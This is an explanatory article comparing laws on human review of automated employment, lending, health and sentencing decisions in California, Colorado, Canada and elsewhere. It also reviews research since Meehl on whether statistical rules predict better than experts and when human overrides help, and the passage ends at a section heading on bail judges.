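SB 947 protects employees but not independent contractors, so it doesn't help many of the couriers and drivers whom the EU's Platform Work Directive covers. The act also doesn't cover decisions about hiring, promotion, pay or scheduling. A collective agreement can waive the act if it does so explicitly, sets out wages and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management.

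### The broader bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 947 follows a first attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), which covered independent contractors as well as employees. Employers would have had to tell workers about a system at least 30 days before first using it, keep a list of all such systems, and tell job applicants if one would help decide whom to hire. The bill would also have barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or main input for employment decisions.

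Governor Newsom vetoed California's No Robo Bosses Act on 13 October 2025. According to HR Dive, he objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" and did not directly address misuse. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) adds that he thought the state's forthcoming privacy regulations already addressed some of the same issues.

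The new act drops the advance notices and the rules on hiring. The successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers narrowed the bill further by removing a right for workers to sue for damages, changing "worker" to "employee", and replacing a right to a copy of 12 months of data with a right to a description of that data.

The vetoed bill was stricter than SB 947 about what the reviewer had to consider. It required her to examine the output and also to compile and review any other information relevant to the decision, which would have pointed Ray's reviewer towards the roster. But it didn't specify what would happen if the reviewer disagreed with the system. SB 947 bars the employer from using the output in that case, so the reviewer's conclusion has legal force even if she is junior to the manager who wants to dismiss Ray.

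### Colorado's review after a bad result

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets an automated decision take effect before human review. The bill was signed on 14 May 2026, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and replaces a broader 2024 state law on AI discrimination. The new law covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits.

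The duty arises when an automated system "materially influences" such a decision and the outcome is adverse. To meet the first condition, the system's output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. This standard is much easier to meet than California's, which uses the word "primarily". An adverse outcome includes a refusal, a termination, a reduction, or terms so much worse than other people's that they effectively limit access.

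The organisation must then explain the decision and the system's role in it within 30 days. If the person asks, it must also tell them how to correct inaccurate data and give them an opportunity for meaningful human review and reconsideration. The right to correction covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores, so a borrower could have a repaid debt removed from her file but could not demand a better score.

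Colorado defines meaningful human review in unusual detail. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. She must be trained in such reviews, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and have enough information to understand the system's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output. She must also not "default to the system output". Training and authority are easy to document, but whether she defaults to the output depends on how she reasons, which can't be determined from her override rate alone.

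If Ray's warehouse were in Denver, his employer would owe him an explanation and, on request, a review. The shift roster is available primary evidence about his speed, so a reviewer who only added up the scan log again would probably not meet the definition. The reviewer would also have the power to reinstate him. But Ray would already be out of work, and he would have to know about his right to a review and ask for one.

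The right to review also applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act doesn't define. An employer that has dismissed one worker would struggle to argue that spending an hour on his file is unreasonable. But an employer that has rejected 40,000 job applicants might say that it can't review every complaint, or that it can afford only a ten-minute check of each. Because the phrase begins with "to the extent", cost seems more likely to justify a less thorough review than no review at all. If cost could justify having no review, the right would be weakest against the organisations that automate the most decisions.

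Individuals can't sue under the Colorado act either. The state's Attorney General enforces it, and companies get a chance to cure violations.

### Colorado's rules are not final

Colorado's act requires the Attorney General to adopt rules on notices and human review by 1 January 2027. His department proposed a first set on 11 August 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, 2026). After receiving more than sixty comments, the department replaced that proposal with an interim draft on 6 October. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the interim draft is not final, and the department scheduled a hearing on it for 26 October.

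Under the August proposal, an organisation would have broken the notice rule if it could not explain how the system influenced a decision. If a risk score was a principal reason for the result, the notice would have had to disclose the score and the data behind it. Citing "internal standards" would not have been enough. Organisations would not have had to accept new information from a person until that person requested a human review, so the review would have been the person's chance to supply facts missing from the file. Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the employer would have had 45 days from the request to complete the review.

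The hardest question was when a system materially influences a decision. The August text offered two possible tests and asked the public to choose. Both included a presumption that an organisation could rebut, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). If the system scored someone, the decision-maker looked at the score, and the decision matched it, the rules would presume material influence. Ray's employer would then need evidence that his manager had exercised independent judgement or relied on other documented factors. The October draft uses a test closer to the one in California's privacy rules and also contains a rebuttable presumption, according to Mondaq's *Revised Draft Rules For The Colorado ADMT Act And Conversational AI Act* (2026).

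The act lists essential government services and public benefits, but the department wrote in its cover letter to the October draft that the act doesn't apply to state and local governments. A Colorado agency that ran a system like Michigan's MIDAS would therefore not have to provide human review under the act, though the department encourages agencies to comply voluntarily.

The act might not take effect on time because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued in federal court. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) notes that the court could block the act before January.

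### California's privacy rules and other employment laws

California's privacy regulator has issued regulations on automated decisions under the California Consumer Privacy Act. Larger businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care in which technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. People can opt out of such decisions, with some exceptions. For example, a business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision.

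A business can avoid these duties by involving a person from the start who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. If Ray's manager does all this, California's privacy rules on automated decisions no longer apply. The state's SB 947 still might, because the manager could meet all three conditions and still rely primarily on the score. The employer may then have to corroborate the decision and send a notice.

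National Law Review's summary of SB 947 also lists Connecticut, Illinois, New York City and Texas among the places that restrict automated tools in important employment decisions. Not all of these restrictions require human review. New York City, for example, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools and notice to candidates, but doesn't require a human to review rejections.

### Who may deny medical care

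California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions. Insurers may use software to help review medical necessity, but it must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on data about a group.

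Federal rules for Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that provide Medicare coverage to older and disabled Americans, have a similar effect. A physician or other health professional with suitable expertise must review a case before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary. Federal guidance from 2024 allows plans to use algorithms as an aid, but a plan must consider a patient's condition before ending her stay in a nursing facility. It can't end the stay just because an algorithm predicted that she would be ready to leave after, for example, 17 days. Colorado has passed a separate law, HB 26-1139, on AI in health insurers' coverage decisions. National Law Review lists it as taking effect on 1 January 2027.

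These rules require human review only for denials, so an insurer can approve treatment automatically. That makes sense if a wrongful refusal does far more harm than a wrongful approval, and it saves doctors from reviewing easy cases. It also means that the reviewer can make the insurer's decisions more generous but not stricter. The review happens even if the patient doesn't ask for it or know about it, whereas Colorado's act requires review only on request.

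### Risk scores in sentencing

A judge sentenced Eric Loomis, so adding a human reviewer would not have answered his complaint. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), he argued that the use of COMPAS risk scores at his sentencing violated his right to due process. He said he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept the weights secret. He also argued that he was entitled to an individual sentence, but the scores were based on how often people like him reoffended, and that the tool should not have taken his sex into account.

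The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments but restricted how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The scores also can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must include a warning to the judge that the method is secret, that the tool compares defendants with a national sample and had not been validated for Wisconsin, and that some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.

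This resembles SB 947's corroboration rule, with a judge in place of the manager. The judge has all the authority a reviewer needs, and the parties can give him any missing facts. But he sees the score before he gives his other reasons. Independent support is easy to find in most criminal files, so a judge influenced by the score can still give reasons that satisfy the test. He also receives a warning to be careful with the score, but no guidance on how far to discount it.

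### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to federal departments that use technology to assist or replace the judgement of officials. Before a system makes its first decision, the department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about the system and the people it will affect. The answers determine the system's impact level, from I to IV, which sets the degree of human involvement required.

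| Level | Likely effect of the decisions | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide alone |
| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high; permanent and irreversible | A person must make the final decision |

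The directive also covers systems that only assist officials, so a department can't avoid it by arguing that an official relied little on the output. The directive's weak point is that the department fills in the questionnaire itself. Level III begins above 50 per cent of the maximum impact score, but a department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for safeguards has its score reduced by 15 per cent. A system with a raw score of 55 per cent would drop to about 47 per cent and Level II, where it may decide without an official. Safeguards would then replace the official even though the stakes for the applicant are the same. This is reasonable if the safeguards prevent more errors than the official would have caught.

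The directive doesn't bind banks or private employers. A Quebec privacy law requires organisations to tell people about decisions based exclusively on automated processing and to let them give their observations to an employee who can review the decision.

### China and Brazil

China's Personal Information Protection Law gives people the right to an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on their rights and interests, and the right to refuse decisions made by automated means alone. Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, but the president vetoed a requirement for human review in 2019, so a human need not do the review.

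### What triggers the duty

| Rule | Trigger | When a person acts |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 947 | Primary reliance on the system | Before the employer uses the output |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Material influence, an adverse outcome and a request | Afterwards |
| California privacy rules | Technology replaces human judgement | Afterwards, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out |
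| SB 1120 and Medicare Advantage | A proposed refusal of care on medical grounds | Before the refusal |
| *State v. Loomis* | Use of a risk score in sentencing | At sentencing |
| Canada's directive | High stakes, assessed in advance | Before the final decision |
| China | A solely automated decision with major effects, and the person's refusal | Afterwards |
| Brazil | A solely automated decision and a request | No human required |

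The number of cases a person reviews depends heavily on what triggers the review. If a system handles 10,000 applications and proposes to refuse 1,500 of them, a duty triggered by high stakes requires a person to review all 10,000 decisions, while one triggered by refusals requires 1,500 reviews. A duty triggered by requests requires only 150 if one refused applicant in ten asks for a review. With the same total reviewer time, each of those 150 cases can get ten times as much attention as it would if every refusal were reviewed, but the other 1,350 refused applicants get no review.

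Review requirements that depend on how much a manager relied on an automated score are the hardest to enforce. An outsider can see that an applicant was refused or that a decision concerned a prison sentence, but not whether a manager gave the score 40 per cent of the weight or 60. California puts the burden of proof on the employer, while Colorado's draft rules presume that the score influenced the decision when the two agree. Both approaches give employers a reason to record why managers made their decisions, but they may also give managers a reason to record other grounds for decisions they actually based on the score.

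## Do statistical rules predict better than experts?

When a statistical rule and an expert use the same information, the rule usually predicts at least as well, and often better. Researchers have found this repeatedly since the 1920s. It matters for override requirements because a loan officer who replaces a score with his own estimate is usually choosing the less accurate method. But the finding holds only under certain conditions, which many real decisions don't meet.

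### Meehl's question

The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the debate its standard form in a 1954 book. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, restates Meehl's question as whether actuarial rules or clinical judgement predict more accurately, given a small set of possible outcomes and a fixed collection of data. Meehl had in mind questions such as whether an applicant will do well in law school, whether a prisoner will reoffend if released, and whether shock therapy will relieve a patient's depression. Each has a yes-or-no answer that someone can check later. He left out open-ended questions because he thought experts were indispensable for those.

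The question is about how to combine data of any kind. A counsellor who forms an impression from two test scores is using clinical judgement, even though the scores are numbers. Statistical prediction can use impressions, as when a formula adds up a patient's age and a psychiatrist's rating of his hostility. A fair test gives both methods the same data, since otherwise the expert might win only because she knew more.

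Meehl's other main ground rule guards against overfitting, as *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) explains. A formula fitted to 50 past students partly reflects chance features of those 50, so it will be more accurate for them than for the next 50. Researchers can avoid this by testing the formula on new people, using a very large sample, or choosing the weights without looking at the outcomes.

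### Burgess's parole rule

The earliest study Meehl found used a rule simple enough to apply by hand. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to predict which prisoners would break the law again after release. He listed 21 factors, including age, type of offence, earlier offences and whether the man had ever held a job. He gave each man one point for every favourable factor and used the total as the prediction. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

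Burgess then compared his rule with two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men who had appeared before the board. Each psychiatrist had marked the men as likely to violate parole, unlikely to violate it, or uncertain. The rule predicted that a man would keep his parole if he had at least ten points. Recht gives these results from Burgess's 1928 report:

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation | Men left without a prediction |
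|---|---|---|---|
| Burgess's rule | 86% | 51% | None |
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% | Those marked uncertain |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% | Those marked uncertain |

The rule was clearly better than the first psychiatrist at predicting violations and better than the second at predicting success. On the other two comparisons, it was level or one point ahead. The rule's task was also harder, because the psychiatrists could skip the men they were unsure about.

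Burgess gave every factor the same weight, which left him little room to overfit, but the rule may still look more accurate than it was if he chose the factors or the ten-point cut-off by looking at the same men's outcomes. Beating two psychiatrists also doesn't make a rule very good. If the board had kept every predicted violator in prison, about half of them would have completed their parole without trouble. Burgess wanted a more liberal parole system and thought his rule would be fairer and less political than the board's discretion.

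### What the meta-analyses found

Many similar comparisons followed. Meehl wrote in 1986 that out of some ninety studies, on subjects from football results to liver disease, hardly half a dozen even weakly favoured the expert. Later researchers replaced such tallies with meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies by a stated method.

William Grove and colleagues published the broadest review in 2000, covering 136 predictions. According to Recht, mechanical methods were more accurate by about five percentage points or more in 46 per cent of them, and the two methods were within about five points of each other in 48 per cent. Experts were substantially better in less than 6 per cent, or about eight predictions. When mechanical methods were better, they were also more often better by a wide margin. Summaries of these figures vary slightly. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus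 Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface to Meehl's book that gives the share in which experts were substantially better as "not more than 5 percent".

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only mental health practitioners. The researchers searched 56 years of research and calculated 92 effect sizes from the 67 studies they found. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than practitioners overall, and 13 per cent more accurate in the most stringent set of studies, which had 48 effect sizes. By Recht's count, 52 per cent of those 48 results favoured the statistical method, 38 per cent showed comparable performance and 10 per cent favoured the practitioner. The size of the advantage depended on what was being predicted, the setting, the type of formula and how much information the practitioners and formulas had.

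These tallies define ties broadly, and a five-point gap matters in a system that decides thousands of cases. But they also show that rules usually have a modest advantage or none. An organisation that replaced its experts with a rule could expect to lose little accuracy and would often gain some. It would also save money, because running a formula costs far less than paying a professional.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence for employers and universities. Kuncel and colleagues found 25 samples in 17 studies that tested both methods against the same outcome, though in some samples the rule and the experts judged different groups of people. With one possible exception, the experts had at least the data the rule used, and in many cases they had more. They measured accuracy by the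 correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means the predictions were useless and 1 means they were perfect.

They also corrected for overfitting in two ways. The stricter estimate is the expected accuracy when an organisation fits a formula to one group and applies it unchanged to the next. The more generous one assumes the organisation keeps refining the weights as data come in.

| Outcome | Samples | Rule, refined weights | Rule, unchanged weights | Expert |
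|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .44 | .40 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | .42 | .36 | .36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | .31 | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | 6 | .58 | .56 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .47 | .46 | .46 |

The rules' largest well-supported lead was in predicting job performance. Their correlation of .44 accounts for about 19 per cent of the differences between workers, compared with 8 per cent for the experts' .28. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires 30 per cent of applicants and uses judgement to combine their data loses a quarter of the improvement its selection system could make in the share of acceptable hires. But on the stricter estimate, the rules had no lead in predicting advancement or academic outcomes other than grades. In one small sample of 38 graduate students, faculty ratings reached a correlation of .74, compared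 with .54 for the rule.

Most of these studies are decades old, and the two on training cover only 188 people. Kuncel and colleagues also accept that researchers may have left some results unpublished, and expect any resulting bias to favour the rules. The true gap could therefore be somewhat smaller, but the missing results are unlikely to hide a general advantage for experts, because experts would surely have wanted to publish one.

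There is less evidence on lending, though one older study is close to Ana's case. Libby (1976) gave loan officers financial information about 60 firms and asked them to predict which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. Dawes and colleagues report that the officers were right 74 per cent of the time and a statistical method 82 per cent.

### Why rules win

Experts lose accuracy mainly because they are inconsistent. If a hiring manager reads the same file on Monday and again on Friday, he may give the interview more weight the second time. A formula gives the same file the same score on both days. Kuncel and colleagues describe this with the lens model, a framework from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It separates an expert's accuracy into parts that researchers can measure:

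- how well the best formula could predict the outcome from the available data;
- how closely the expert's usual weights match the weights in that formula;
- how consistently the expert applies those weights;
- how much the expert picks up that no such formula captures.

Studies typically find that the last part is zero or very small, so the expert's accuracy is roughly the product of the other three. If the best formula correlates at .44 with job performance, the manager's usual weights produce scores that correlate at .9 with the formula's, and his consistency is .7, then his accuracy will be about .44 × .9 × .7 = .28. The .9 and .7 are invented, but they illustrate how a manager with nearly the right idea of what matters can lose more than a third of the available accuracy.

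Researchers can take an expert's past predictions, work out the average weight he gave each piece of information, and turn those weights into a formula. The formula usually predicts better than the expert does. Since it uses only his own weights, the improvement comes from applying them the same way each time.

The exact weights matter little. In a 1979 paper on what he called improper linear models, Robyn Dawes argued that a rule can do well even if nobody has calculated the best weights, as long as each factor counts in the right direction. Suppose the best formula gives one test twice the weight of another, and the two tests correlate at .5. Weighting them equally produces scores that correlate at .98 with those of the best formula. If the best formula's scores correlate at .44 with the outcome, the equal-weight scores correlate at .43. The two sets of scores would correlate less if the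 tests were unrelated, but in data about people, useful predictors tend to be correlated. Students with good grades, for example, usually have good test scores.

The studies that Kuncel and colleagues collected support this. Eight of their 25 comparisons used rules that added or averaged the scores with equal weights, and in all eight the rule correlated more strongly with the outcome than the experts' judgments did. Equal weights also avoid overfitting because they aren't fitted to data. This is partly why Burgess could predict so well with 21 points and without a computer.

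Experts also have difficulty when much of the outcome is unpredictable. Whether a released prisoner reoffends may depend on which old friends he happens to meet in his first week out, which nobody can record in his file beforehand. Statistical methods include a term for such unexplained variation, which keeps the formula from being fitted to it. People are more inclined to look for an explanation of each case. They can usually explain afterwards why a particular parolee failed, but they forget the men with the same history who did well. Dawes and colleagues think that explaining past failures this way leads people to overrate their ability to predict the next one.

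### Recht's argument from averages

Recht thinks the result can be explained with much less psychology. He argues that once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score, statistical rules win "almost by definition".

Suppose 100 loan applicants have files identical to Ana's, and nine of them will default. Anyone who uses only the files has to give all 100 the same predicted probability of default. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the gap between the predicted probability and what happened, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 9 per cent has an average score of .09 × .91² + .91 × .09² = .0819. An officer who predicts either 4 or 14 per cent averages .0844. No prediction scores better than 9 per cent, the rate at which these applicants default.

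The general version divides everyone into groups with identical data. Let N be the number of people, x the data in a file, n(x) the number of people with that file, and q(x) the share of them who have the outcome. If p(x) is the prediction for that group and S(p, y) is the penalty for predicting p when the result is y, the average penalty is

Σₓ (n(x) / N) × [ q(x) × S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q(x)) × S(p(x), 0) ]

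Each bracket concerns a single group, so the total is lowest when we choose the best prediction for each group separately. The only information about outcomes in a bracket is the rate q(x), so the best prediction depends only on that rate and the chosen penalty. With the Brier score, the best prediction equals the rate. If the penalty depends only on whether the prediction is right or wrong, the best prediction is the more common outcome in the group.

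Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" to mean that the choice of measure determines which procedure is best. He describes the contest between statistical rules and experts as rigged, because it restricts the problem to machine-readable data and simple outcomes and then scores the answers statistically.

The algebra is right, but it shows only that no expert limited to the file can beat the best possible rule. That rule depends on rates that nobody knows until the outcomes are in, so a bank has to estimate them from past borrowers. This can be difficult even with a short list of facts. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow 2,097,152 different files, and he had 1,000 men for the comparison with the psychiatrists, so he could not have looked up the rate for each file. Adding up points was a good shortcut, but a bad one could lose to an experienced officer. Recht accepts that people can build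 statistical rules badly, with too few factors, too many, or uninformative ones. Only studies of actual rules and experts can show how often this happens, so the meta-analyses remain the better evidence.

The argument also doesn't apply to an officer who knows something outside the file, as in a broken-leg case. Meehl proposed checking such claims statistically too, by recording each time an expert says a case is different and counting how often the expert is right.

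### When the expert has more information

The most common objection is that real experts don't work from a fixed file. A doctor examines the patient, and a loan officer can ask Ana about her new contract. In some of the studies where experts predicted better than the rule, they had gathered information this way. In 1989, for example, a critical care specialist predicted patients' outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE II, after taking a history, examining the patients and reading the laboratory results.

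Dawes and colleagues reply that an expert's win of this kind is ambiguous, because the rule might have won with the same observations. An expert's defeat is more informative, because if she had all the rule's information and more but still predicted less well, the extra information can't have made up for the way she combined it. Experts have lost in this way in studies of parole, personnel selection and heart disease. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee with full application files predicted graduate students' success less accurately than their grade averages alone did. Dawes and colleagues also report that APACHE III, a later version of the critical care system, predicted survival in intensive care better than doctors' judgement.

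This is a good reply to the claim that experts are better at combining information, but it doesn't help much on the day Ana applies. Her bank's current rule ignores delivery contracts, though the bank could add a field for them next year. So the practical comparison is between the current rule and an officer who can make a phone call, and which predicts better may vary by bank.

### When experts supply the inputs

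Rules often rely on experts for their data, but can combine that data better than the experts do. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and gave each slide an overall severity rating. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly well.

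Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people collect information well and should spend their time on that, so the evidence against expert prediction does not justify getting rid of experts. A law could follow the same division by requiring a person to interview the applicant and check the record while a formula combines the results. Most override requirements instead give the person a say over the final result.

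Experts may also fall less far behind statistical rules when they have to collect and rate the evidence in a fixed way before judging. Chevalier (2017) compared the total scores on risk assessment tools with the summary ratings that professionals made using the same tools, in 69 samples with 10,871 people. The total scores would rank a person who had the outcome above a person who did not 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for the professionals' ratings, a difference that was not statistically significant. On average, the professionals' final judgement made little difference to accuracy.

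### When only some outcomes are visible

Researchers can score a prediction only if they learn what happened. They can't learn how prisoners who were denied parole would have behaved, or whether applicants a bank refused would have repaid. If the experts chose whom to release, the data leave out the prisoners they rated worst, and their ratings may look less accurate than they were.

Dawes and colleagues discuss a study of parole in Pennsylvania, where the board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 final decisions. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted the failures (the correlations were .06 at most), whereas a rule based on type of offence, past convictions and recent prison misconduct reached .22. A defender of the interviewers could object that they had already done the important work by keeping the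 worst risks in prison. Dawes and colleagues reply that nobody has produced evidence for this, and that critics need a new excuse of this kind for every study.

A stronger answer is that the board granted parole in 84.7 per cent of cases, so few outcomes are missing. If the ratings had correlated at .40 with failure among all the prisoners, and the board had released the best-rated 85 per cent, the correlation among those released would still have been about .33 under standard statistical assumptions. Selection on that scale can't reduce a good forecast's correlation to .06. The objection also doesn't apply to the studies of bankruptcy and Hodgkin's disease, where the experts' predictions had no influence on which outcomes the researchers saw.

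The problem is much more serious for a bank that refuses most applicants. If the bank fits its rule only to people it accepted, the 9 per cent estimate for Ana is an extrapolation from borrowers who looked safer than she does. An officer's estimate would be just as untested. The bank could test both estimates by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept the extra defaults.

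A prediction can also change the outcome. When staff on a psychiatric ward expect a patient to become violent, they take precautions, and if these work, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. The same happens to a statistical rule's warnings once staff start acting on its scores.

### When the population changes

Statistical rules go out of date. Recht points out that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems to keep them accurate, while medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. An expert might notice that a local factory has closed and adjust her forecasts immediately.

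Kuncel and colleagues say they know of no evidence that experts do this successfully. They also say that what makes a good manager has changed little since the 1950s, and that a simple weighted rule stays mostly accurate unless a factor that used to count in someone's favour starts to count against them. Their argument is plausible for hiring, but Recht's examples come from fields where conditions change faster or the systems are more complicated, so both may be right about their own cases.

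Rules are also easier to correct than people, provided a statistician compares earlier predictions with the results and adjusts the weights. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of 82 American law schools, which used college grades and admission test scores to predict students' performance over three years. Moving each school's weights partway towards the average for all schools generally gave better predictions than using either the school's own weights from the year before or the overall average. Few clinical psychologists, by contrast, check on their patients years later to see whether their forecasts came true. But a bank can update its rule only with the outcomes it sees, so the missing records of refused applicants are a problem here too.

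### The choice of what to predict

Every comparison depends on which outcome someone chose to measure. In Pennsylvania, "failure" included absconding and technical violations of parole as well as new crimes, and most crimes are never recorded. In hiring studies, job performance usually means a supervisor's rating, and a rule that predicts those ratings well will also reproduce any prejudice in them. The contest is fair because the experts were trying to predict the same outcome, but that doesn't show it was the right outcome to care about.

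Even with an agreed outcome, two methods can make different mistakes. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that differences between rules and doctors in diagnosis probably come from different thresholds for calling a result positive. For example, if 100 of 1,000 patients have a blood clot, a rule might send 300 patients for a scan and find 95 of the clots, while a doctor might send 200 and find 90. The rule would find five more clots but send 95 more people without clots for a scan. Which method is better depends on how much harm a missed clot does compared with an unnecessary scan.

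Some purposes cannot be measured. Recht notes that doctors and judges often consider benefits that no statistical evaluation measures, and that the person affected cares more about her own case than about the average. If a loan officer lends to Ana because he thinks the bank should support local traders, he disagrees with the bank's policy rather than its prediction. Meehl's evidence is about prediction, so it is no reason to stop him.

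### Physicians and current AI systems

In 1986 Meehl noted that computers could barely recognise printed characters. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text, can now process a patient's electronic record, including the doctor's written notes. Recht regards AI as the latest name for the methods Meehl was describing, which suggests that statistical rules can now use much of the information that once gave experts an advantage.

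A contest between physicians and such a system may or may not answer Meehl's question, depending on its design. Suppose a hospital gives twenty doctors and a language model the same 500 discharge records and asks which patients will be readmitted within 30 days. Each prediction has two possible answers, and the hospital can check it against what happened. If the model was not trained on these patients' outcomes, the contest answers Meehl's question, with the model as a more elaborate statistical rule.

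In a contest based on published case reports, doctors and the system each propose a diagnosis without a fixed list of answers. The system may have seen the cases in training, and a physician has already decided which findings to report, which is often the hardest part of the work. A high score would show that the system can name a disease from a well-prepared description. A health insurer couldn't conclude from it that the same system can predict when a patient is ready to leave a nursing facility. A trial that compares doctors who have an AI assistant with doctors who don't measures how people use advice, so it can't show whether the doctors or the system would predict better alone.

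Unlike Burgess's points, a language model may give two different answers to the same record, depending on its settings. This brings back some of the inconsistency that makes experts less accurate. A hospital could ask the model several times and average the answers. Kuncel and colleagues recommend much the same for human experts, saying that an organisation that insists on using judgement will probably gain most by averaging the ratings of several people.

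## Does letting people override a good rule improve decisions?

People who override a good rule often make decisions less accurate, although some make them more accurate. In one American city, about nine in ten bail judges did worse than the algorithm they were overriding, and the rest did better. In a randomised trial in Wisconsin, judges made fewer mistakes on some measures than they would have made by always following the recommendation. A reviewer who can see the rule's answer has an easier task than the experts in Meehl's contests, because she only has to recognise the cases the rule gets wrong, not predict better than it across all cases.

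### The professor's broken leg

In Meehl's best-known example, as Recht retells it, an actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should lower the estimate to nearly zero.

This override is justified because the fact is rare, decisive and easy to check. The professor has hardly ever had a broken leg before, so his past Fridays can't show how much it matters, but even without data it's clear that a man with his leg in plaster will probably stay at home.

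Few facts that reviewers rely on are this clear. Ana's delivery contract resembles a broken leg in that her bank's rule ignores it, but it is less decisive because the customer might cancel. It is also less rare. Many small traders sign new contracts, so the bank could record these contracts for a year or two and add their effect on defaults to the rule.

Meehl still wanted to score such overrides as a group. A single success proves little, because a reviewer can feel equally sure about a good reason and a bad one. Suppose an observer follows the professor for 100 Fridays. The table predicts a visit every time and is right on 90 of them. She overrides it on 12 Fridays, once because of the leg and 11 times because he looked tired, had essays to mark or disliked the rain. He stays at home on four of the 12. Her overrides correct four predictions and make eight correct ones wrong, so she gets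 86 right. If she had overridden the table only for the leg, she would have got 91 right.

### How often an override has to be right

Let q be the share of all cases that a reviewer overrides, and w the share of those overrides in which the rule was wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, reversing a wrong answer makes it right and reversing a right answer makes it wrong. The overrides therefore add qw correct decisions and remove q(1 − w), so accuracy changes by

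qw − q(1 − w) = q(2w − 1)

The change in accuracy is positive only if w is more than one half. For the bank reviewer in the earlier example, q = 0.1 and w = 0.4, so accuracy changes by 0.1 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.02, from 85 to 83 per cent.

The rule's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, but a more accurate rule makes it harder to reach one half. If the rule is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, the decisions the reviewer overrides must be wrong more than ten times as often as decisions picked at random. The formula also implies that a reviewer who overrides 1 per cent of decisions can't change overall accuracy by more than one percentage point, however good or bad her judgement is.

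The break-even point moves when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Let R be the harm of refusing a borrower who would have repaid, and A the harm of lending to one who defaults. When an officer reverses refusals, each good override saves R and each bad one costs A, so she does more good than harm if

wR > (1 − w)A, or w > A / (A + R)

If R is three times A, the officer needs to be right one quarter of the time when she reverses a refusal, as before, but three quarters of the time when she reverses an approval, because the two harms change places. She might reasonably approve a loan on a hunch but demand strong evidence before blocking one. American rules that require a physician's involvement only before an insurer refuses care follow the same logic.

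### Outcomes that nobody sees

To use these formulas, an organisation has to know how often the rule was wrong in the cases its reviewers overrode. In bail decisions, a court can learn this only for defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice, because nobody can observe whether those detained against its advice would have returned for trial. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

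Whether judges do better than an algorithm can depend on what we assume detained defendants would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests two extreme assumptions, that none of them would have broken the conditions of release and that all of them would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0 to 98 per cent between these extremes. Any useful answer therefore needs a better estimate of what detained people would have done.

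### Sixty-two bail judges

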